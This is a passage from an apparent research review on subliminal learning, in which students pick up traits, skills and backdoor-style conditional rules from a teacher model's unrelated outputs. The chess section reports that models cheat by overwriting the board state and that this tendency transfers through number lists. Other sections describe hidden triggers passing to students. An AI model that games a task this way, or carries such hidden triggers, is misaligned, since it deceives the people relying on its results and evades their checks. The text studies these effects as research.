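A student that only has to learn one direction shouldn't need many trainable dimensions, and Nief and colleagues seemed to find that too many prevent transfer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number lists at various LoRA ranks. The original model named cats in 9.5 per cent of its answers, while students of the cat-loving teacher did so in 11 per cent at rank 2, 39 per cent at rank 8 and 1 per cent at rank 128. The best rank depended on the animal. The preference for eagles rose from 23 per cent at rank 8 to 72 per cent at rank 128. Since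 full fine-tuning also failed to produce transfer, they concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

But they used the same learning rate for every rank. They set the constant $\alpha$ equal to $r$, so the LoRA addition is $BA$, a sum of $r$ matrices of rank one. If each training step changes every term by a similar amount, the sum changes less when there are fewer terms. Low ranks therefore need a higher learning rate.

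Feng reproduced the inverted U at the learning rate Nief and colleagues used. The inverted U disappeared when Feng chose the best learning rate for each LoRA rank, excluding students that had become incoherent. However, rank 256 and full fine-tuning still failed to produce transfer at any learning rate with 10,000 lists. With 250,000 lists, preferences for owls and dogs transferred at every LoRA rank, but full fine-tuning needed even more lists.

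Feng also identified two reasons why earlier experiments might have missed some transfer. First, counting a student's answers can't detect a rise in a token's probability while that probability is still low, because the sampling settings exclude improbable tokens. In one run with full fine-tuning, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly all along, but the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, then suddenly began to do so often. Second, Blank and colleagues used the same random seed for every request when generating the number lists they released, which made the lists less varied. The first number in each list had an entropy of 6.7 bits, equivalent to about 100 equally likely values, compared with 9.6 bits, or nearly 800 values, in newly generated lists.

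Full fine-tuning needs much less data when the teacher is steered. Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer in all four of their models from 10,000 lists, probably because a vector trained to produce the trait affects the numbers more than a prompt does. Blank and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned students of steered teachers moved along the teacher's vector, with cosine similarities above 0.3 for every trait, although the effect was weaker than with LoRA.

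Feng leaves open why higher ranks need more data. The reason may be the sampling noise that Chen, Ding and colleagues analysed. This noise adds some error along every trainable direction, so a student model with more directions accumulates more total error. However, their student models could adjust only a steering vector, so extending the result to different LoRA ranks is speculative.

This reasoning also doesn't explain why transfer grew with rank when Feng used preference data selected by the log-linear method. That trend appeared when students wrote short stories, but not when they named a favourite animal in one word. Low rank thus makes transfer easier with number lists, but transfer doesn't require it, and low rank may hinder transfer with other data. The best rank in a given experiment is also weak evidence of how many dimensions the trait has.

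### The choice of optimiser

Whether transfer depends on the optimiser is also disputed. Blank and colleagues argued that transfer between language models requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, after plain gradient descent failed in their experiments. They attribute the failure to a few LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominate each step and outweigh the small component along the teacher's vector.

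One of their own tests suggests that adaptive steps aren't essential. They froze the tenth of the weights that Adam would have scaled down the most and gave all the others the same learning rate. The liking for cats still transferred.

Nief and colleagues report that plain gradient descent worked about as well as AdamW, a variant of Adam, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt also got plain gradient descent to work after searching for suitable settings. They needed learning rates of 0.3 to 1, compared with 0.0002 to 0.0009 for Adam. Their result shows that plain gradient descent can transfer a trait, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about prompted teachers because their teachers were steered.

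### A preference stored like a fact

Nief and colleagues also looked for the part of the student that contains the new preference. They trained and tested students with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen", and switched the LoRA changes on or off at particular tokens and layers. Most of the preference remained when the changes were active only at the token "Qwen" in the MLP layers of the first half of the model. The preference almost vanished when the changes were active everywhere else. At ranks below 64, the largest rank-one component of each LoRA change alone produced most of the effect.

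This closely resembles how early MLP layers recall facts about a subject when they process its name, and it also resembles ROME's rank-one edits. The student seems to have learned a similar association, with "Qwen" as the key and a vector that favours cats as the value. Nief and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may use the process that normally recalls facts about a named subject.

The vector still works at token positions other than the name's. When Nief and colleagues copied the relevant MLP outputs into an untrained model with a ChatGPT system prompt, the preference appeared for many of the positions they tried. It didn't appear when they copied the outputs only at the last token before the answer, so attention apparently has to process the signal first.

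The preference therefore combines a single direction with an input-dependent trigger. It can transfer because "Qwen" appears in every training example, which keeps the trigger active while the student learns from the numbers, but Curie's name never appears in those examples. When the system prompt was empty, the effect moved to the formatting tokens that mark the start of each turn. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues removed those tokens too.

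The choice of key also affects how much transfers. When the student's system prompt named ChatGPT instead of Qwen during both training and testing, the preference for wolves at rank 8 rose from 21 to 98 per cent. The preference for cats, which reached 39 per cent with the Qwen prompt, didn't transfer at all. A prediction based only on the teacher's vector would miss this difference, because the change was in the student's prompt.

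## Transfer of skills, conditional rules and memorised data

Most of the evidence so far concerns favourite animals, colours and general misbehaviour, which should transfer if the geometric explanation is right. A harder test of that explanation is content that a constant shift seems unable to supply, such as a new skill, a rule that applies only to certain prompts, or a set of arbitrary associations. In four experiments with Qwen models, Dubiński and colleagues transferred two skills, a conditional rule and a tendency to cheat, though every student fell short of its teacher.

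### An arbitrary function

The first skill is computing the outputs of a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters, which no model could have learned to do in pretraining. Dubiński and colleagues created this network, which turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. They trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. The teacher then continued 250,000 short word lists and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. They discarded any text with digits or words from the task prompt, then trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for the remaining text, after removing digits and number words from those probabilities too.

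They scored each of the four outputs by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{average}}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{model}}$ is the sum of the model's squared errors on the test questions, and $E_{\text{average}}$ is the same sum for a rule that always gives the average of the correct answers. A perfect model scores 1, and that rule scores 0.

The student scored an average of 0.38 across the four outputs, and the teacher scored 0.92. The best linear formula for the 50,000 examples scored 0.27, so the student seems to have learned some of the function's nonlinear part too. Before training, the model answered only 3 of 3,000 questions with four whole numbers.

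The nonlinear part didn't transfer as well for two other random networks. Their students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas (0.27 and 0.26). But those formulas were fitted to 50,000 labelled examples and the students saw none, so even these scores are good evidence of transfer.

When the student trained on sampled tokens instead of probabilities, it scored 0.00, although all its answers had the right format. The format is the same for every question, which makes it more like a disposition, whereas the right numbers depend on the input. This fits the earlier estimate from a single linear layer, which suggested that logit distillation should help most with input-dependent changes.

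It is less clear why word lists contain any information about the function. One possible reason is that the teacher was trained only on this task, so nothing in its training discouraged changes to how it handles other text. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into narrow training data weakens the traces that the training leaves on unrelated text, and doing the same here might weaken this transfer.

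### Letter counting

The original model could already count letters, though poorly. It gave the right number 27.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score about 9 per cent, because the test included each count from 0 to 10 equally often.

Dubiński and colleagues trained two teachers, each on 39,600 labelled examples, then trained students on 11,000 of each teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. They removed anything about spelling or counting letters from the students' data and trained the students only on sampled tokens. The students' accuracy rose to 44.1 per cent when teacher and student had LoRA on all linear layers, and to 59.8 per cent when both had it only in the attention layers. The teachers scored 97.6 and 95.2 per cent. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6 per cent.

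A student's accuracy could improve without the student counting any better, for example if it stopped guessing too low. Dubiński and colleagues tried a system prompt that warned the model against low guesses, but no prompt they tested raised accuracy above 29.8 per cent.

The skill didn't pass to a different base model. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 per cent, close to chance, but reached 80.9 per cent when trained directly on letter counting. The transfer of animal preferences has the same limitation.

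### Comparison with a steering vector

According to Blank and colleagues, a student acquires a trait by learning a single steering vector. To test whether a single vector could account for each of the two skills, Dubiński and colleagues trained a separate vector for each task directly on its labelled examples. They added the vector to one layer's MLP output at the last token of the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged.

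On the random function, the vector did about as well as the student, with an $R^2$ of 0.39. Adding the same vector to every prompt can produce answers that depend on the input, because a constant vector can activate computations that are already in the model. For example, suppose a later layer computes $\max(0, x - 10)$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 5. Its output is always zero, but adding 10 to $x$ makes the output equal to the original $x$.

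The vector did much worse on unfamiliar inputs. In one test, the researchers added 0.5 to every input number and recalculated the correct answers. In another, they wrote the original numbers as English words.

| Inputs | Linear formula | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The same numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
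| Whole numbers as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

When the inputs shifted by 0.5, the student and the teacher each kept about 76 per cent of their original score, while the vector kept 28 per cent. The student therefore seems to have learned part of how the teacher computes the function, whereas the vector mostly fitted the training examples.

The results for letter counting are similar. The vector raised accuracy to 48.8 per cent, a gain two thirds as large as the best student's, so a constant change can bring out much of this skill. For counts of 11 to 15, which the teacher hadn't trained on, accuracy was zero with the vector and 11.1 per cent for the best student.

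These comparisons rule out one vector in one layer as a full substitute for the student's training, but not several vectors in different layers. Blank and colleagues often added theirs in every layer. The researchers also trained the vector from scratch instead of extracting it from a student, so the experiment shows more about what a vector can do than about how the student changed.

System prompts did worse than vectors. Even with 128 examples of the random function in its prompt, the model made larger errors than it would have by always giving the average answer. This counts against the view that transfer only moves a model towards some system prompt, although training might move it to a position that no actual prompt can reach.

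### Why training only the attention layers helped

New skills transferred better when neither teacher nor student could change its MLP layers, which is surprising if those layers hold most of a model's knowledge. The difference was even larger for the conditional rule in the next experiment, which was to answer in French when the prompt contains a female name. Students followed the rule on 23.5 per cent of such prompts with rank-8 LoRA in the attention layers, but never on more than 1 per cent with rank-8 LoRA in all layers.

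Attention-only training may give stronger transfer because the student has fewer trainable weights. In support of this, rank-1 LoRA in all layers gave 3.5 per cent, better than rank 8 in all layers. However, rank 1 in all layers presumably also has fewer trainable weights than rank 8 in the attention layers alone, and it gave much weaker transfer. The number of weights is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the results also varied a lot between random seeds.

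Where the teacher is changed may matter more. Many neurons in an MLP layer respond only to particular patterns, so a teacher can attach a new skill to neurons that are nearly inactive while it writes unrelated text. Attention layers apply their matrices to the vector at every token, so a change there may be harder to confine to one kind of prompt. If so, restricting the teacher's LoRA to attention layers leaves more of a trace in the transfer data. This restriction also seems to make learning harder, since an attention-only teacher needed 50,000 examples of the random function to match a teacher with LoRA in all layers trained on 25,000.

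All of this is consistent with the idea that MLP layers store knowledge. The frozen MLP layers still process whatever the attention layers pass to them, so a change in attention can use what they contain. Attention can also store associations itself, particularly in Qwen models. Dubiński and colleagues restricted teacher and student together, which makes it hard to tell whose restriction helped. Training only the MLP layers, with the same number of adjustable weights, would be another useful comparison.

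### Rules that apply only to some prompts

Answering in French when the prompt contains a female name is an example of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. This backdoor is a good test of the third premise because number lists contain neither names nor French. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, answered in French on 95.5 per cent of prompts with female names and never on other prompts.

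For the transfer data, Dubiński and colleagues kept the half of the teacher's number lists that were most characteristic of it, about 90,000 lists. They trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for the few tokens that occur in such lists. Three students answered in French on 15.0, 16.8 and 38.8 per cent of prompts with female names, an average of 23.5 per cent. They never did so when the prompt had a male name or no name.

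An input-dependent change can therefore pass through data that never contain the trigger. This contradicts the strongest version of the third premise, but the rule is simpler than a typical fact. The students also answered in French to 20.2 per cent of prompts with female names that their teachers hadn't trained on, so they had learned to link a category and a language, both of which the model presumably already represents. A fact about Marie Curie needs a key that distinguishes her from everyone else, and such a key is probably less active in number lists than a broad category is.

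The rule also transferred through sampled tokens, but this took 4.5 million number lists, 50 times as many. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples. Its rate of French answers to prompts with female names reached 17.0 per cent, then fell to 8.5 per cent by the end of training. Its teacher got the rule from a steering vector at the last token of the prompt instead of from LoRA. This transfer is compatible with the steering-vector account, since one vector was enough to give the teacher a conditional rule.

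Much smaller experiments with sampled tokens found no transfer of a conditional rule. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which they did at least 98.5 per cent of the time. Students trained on sampled text, either number lists or answers to ordinary questions, refused triggered requests 1.7 per cent of the time on average, slightly less often than the original models (2.2 per cent). However, each student trained on only 3,000 examples, which, judging by the French experiment, is far too few to conclude that sampled text can't transmit such rules.

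Logit distillation on the same number lists raised the refusal rate to an average of 9.9 per cent. The highest rate from number lists was 35.0 per cent, in a Gemma student whose trigger was a five-digit number. Refusal rates were highest, up to 85.5 per cent, when the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for answers to ordinary questions and the trigger was three common words. Those words appear often in the questions, so the transfer data were somewhat related to the trigger.

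The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. The students refused in different words, and none produced that sentence exactly. Some Qwen students' refusals objected to the trigger, for example because it isn't a valid SQL keyword, though the teacher's sentence doesn't mention any trigger. The tendency to refuse transferred more readily than the memorised wording, as the geometric explanation would predict. The wording still transferred in part, as the sentence's average log-probability per token in the larger Gemma student rose from −3.20 to −0.58 after logit distillation on the ordinary questions.

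### Cheating at chess

Dubiński and colleagues' last experiment tests a behaviour that is closer to a disposition, although it takes many steps. A model plays chess against a strong program and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the state of the board. The researchers steered a Qwen3.6-27B teacher with a vector that made it try to cheat in every game, and had it write 100,000 number lists.

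Three students trained on the teacher's probabilities for these lists. They tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games on average and won 43.2 per cent, while the original model tried to cheat in 10.9 per cent. Students of an unsteered teacher and of teachers steered with random vectors cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games. So neither training on numbers alone nor steering the teacher with a random vector explains the increase.

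The original model already cheated sometimes, so the numbers only had to make the student more inclined to cheat; they didn't have to transmit a method of cheating. The experiment extends the evidence on steered teachers from naming animals to long sequences of actions, but it doesn't test whether new knowledge can transfer.

### Labels that the student never saw

Arbitrary memorised data are a more direct test of new knowledge. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on inputs with randomly assigned labels. Because these labels follow no pattern, the teachers could succeed only by memorising them. The researchers then trained students on the teachers' probabilities over all possible labels (soft labels) for some of the inputs, and tested the students on the rest.

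They softened the probabilities by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before converting the logits into probabilities. For logits of 10, 5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. A temperature of 20 gives 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, so the student learns much more about how the teacher ranks the labels it didn't choose.

In the language-model experiment, a GPT-2 teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 labels. Students trained on soft labels for 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the sequences gave the right label for 21.3, 52.4 and 65.2 per cent of the remaining sequences, respectively. Random guessing would score 0.1 per cent.

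A linear model makes the reason clear. Suppose that a teacher with $d = 1{,}600$ weights $w$ has memorised one of two labels for each of 2,000 random inputs. The sign of the logit $w \cdot x$ determines the label of an input $x$. If a student receives the exact logits for 1,600 of these inputs, it has 1,600 equations for 1,600 unknown weights, so it can calculate $w$ and then all 400 hidden labels. If $\rho$ is the share of the $n$ inputs that the student sees, this works when

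$$\rho n \geq d.$$

A linear teacher can memorise random labels for up to about $2d$ inputs, so over some range of dataset sizes it memorises every label and the student can recover them all.

High-dimensional memorised content can therefore transfer in full, which contradicts the third premise if that premise is about the number of directions. However, the student's inputs came from the same distribution as the hidden ones, and it learned to produce the same kind of label. The equivalent for birthplaces would be to train a student on the teacher's probabilities over all cities for 800 people, then ask it about 200 others. Number lists contain neither the names nor the cities, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could transmit the same information.

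In another experiment on small networks, setting the smallest values in each soft label to zero reduced accuracy on the hidden data. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that keeping only a teacher's most probable answers, as Dubiński and colleagues did, could prevent memorised data from transferring.

### Direct evidence on ordinary facts

No published study appears to have trained ordinary facts, such as invented birthplaces, into a language model and then tested whether a student model learns them from the first model's unrelated outputs. The claim that facts don't transfer this way therefore rests on theory and less direct experiments.

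Morgulis and Hewitt tried to transfer false statements that look like facts, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". These became more probable in students of steered teachers, though the probability stayed low, and prompted teachers did not pass them on. The steering vector for the Obama phrase clearly affected the number lists, since a vector trained on the lists alone had a cosine similarity with it of 0.82 in DeepSeek and 0.42 in Qwen. At high strength, the recovered vector made Qwen repeat the phrase in reply to neutral questions.

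This is what one would expect from a tendency to say certain words, since Morgulis and Hewitt trained the teacher's vector only to make the phrase probable. To test whether the student had learned a fact, they would have had to ask it who runs Apple or what Obama's job is, and check that its answers about other companies hadn't changed.

Mansurov and colleagues came closer to testing stored knowledge. They trained teachers on the 448 questions of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and tested students on 198 of those questions. The four students' average score rose from 26.3 to 29.4 per cent after they trained on 3,000 number lists. The researchers conclude that knowledge of the benchmark had transferred.

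The evidence for this is weak. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, and a score near 28 per cent on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. For one student, the researchers ran a control with a teacher that had not trained on GPQA. The control scored 28.3 per cent and the student scored 29.8 per cent, a difference of three questions. Most results come from a single training run. Full fine-tuning on so few lists also makes transfer less likely. Feng found that even animal preferences from prompted teachers didn't transfer this way with 10,000 lists.

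The difference was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A small Qwen student scored 56.3 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher that had trained on ARC, compared with 47.4 per cent for the control. The teacher had trained on different questions from those in the test, so the student can't have gained by learning memorised answers. It may have become better at choosing a letter in the required format, for instance by losing a bias towards one letter. The teacher was a larger Qwen model with different starting weights, a setting in which preferences rarely transfer. *Data Laundering* (2024) had reported that meaningless artificial data could raise students' benchmark scores, and suggested that the format of the data might be enough.

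Facts can fail to transfer even when the training questions are about them. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, represented facts as tables that assign a random digit to every pair of digits. One group of teachers had learned five tables that the students hadn't, and another could combine familiar tables in branching calculations. The students trained by on-policy distillation on questions about the missing content. On average, students solved 79.1 per cent of calculations with new branching patterns, but answered only 13.1 per cent of simple questions about the new tables. Students of a teacher with no extra knowledge scored 0.7 and 0.03 per cent.

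The result was similar for real facts. A teacher trained on 809 questions about events in 2026 answered 84.6 per cent of them correctly. Its student's score fell from 11.3 to 9.6 per cent after training on the same questions, while the score of a mathematics teacher's student rose from 17.4 to 23.9 per cent on competition problems.

Tang and Yang trace most of the difference for facts to the loss function. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, which weights differences between the two models by the student's probabilities. The forward KL divergence weights them by the teacher's. With $p_S(k)$ and $p_T(k)$ for the two models' probabilities of token $k$, the gradients with respect to the student's logit for that token are

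$$g_{\text{reverse}} = p_S(k)\left[\log\frac{p_S(k)}{p_T(k)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\right], \qquad g_{\text{forward}} = p_S(k) - p_T(k).$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the student assigns the correct one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher assigns it 0.99. The gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is −0.989 for the forward KL loss and about −0.011 for the reverse, so the forward loss raises that logit about 86 times as strongly. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11 to 54 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 33 to 94 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

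They also found that fact training and skill training changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions. This is weak evidence that models store the two differently, because unrelated changes to so many weights are usually close to perpendicular anyway. In Qwen3-4B, fact training had its largest effect in the final layers, later than the MLP layers that Meng and colleagues identified in GPT-2 XL.

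A teacher's uncertainty can also hinder the transfer of facts. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), a model in ordinary pretraining learned 67 per cent of the facts a potential teacher was most certain about, but only 5 per cent of those the teacher was least certain about. Most of the facts the model still lacked were therefore ones the teacher couldn't state with confidence.

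A fair test with number lists would need a teacher that knows the new facts well and a loss that can transmit them. Logit distillation with forward KL, which Dubiński and colleagues used, meets the second condition. Training on sampled tokens gives the same loss on average, but with more noise.
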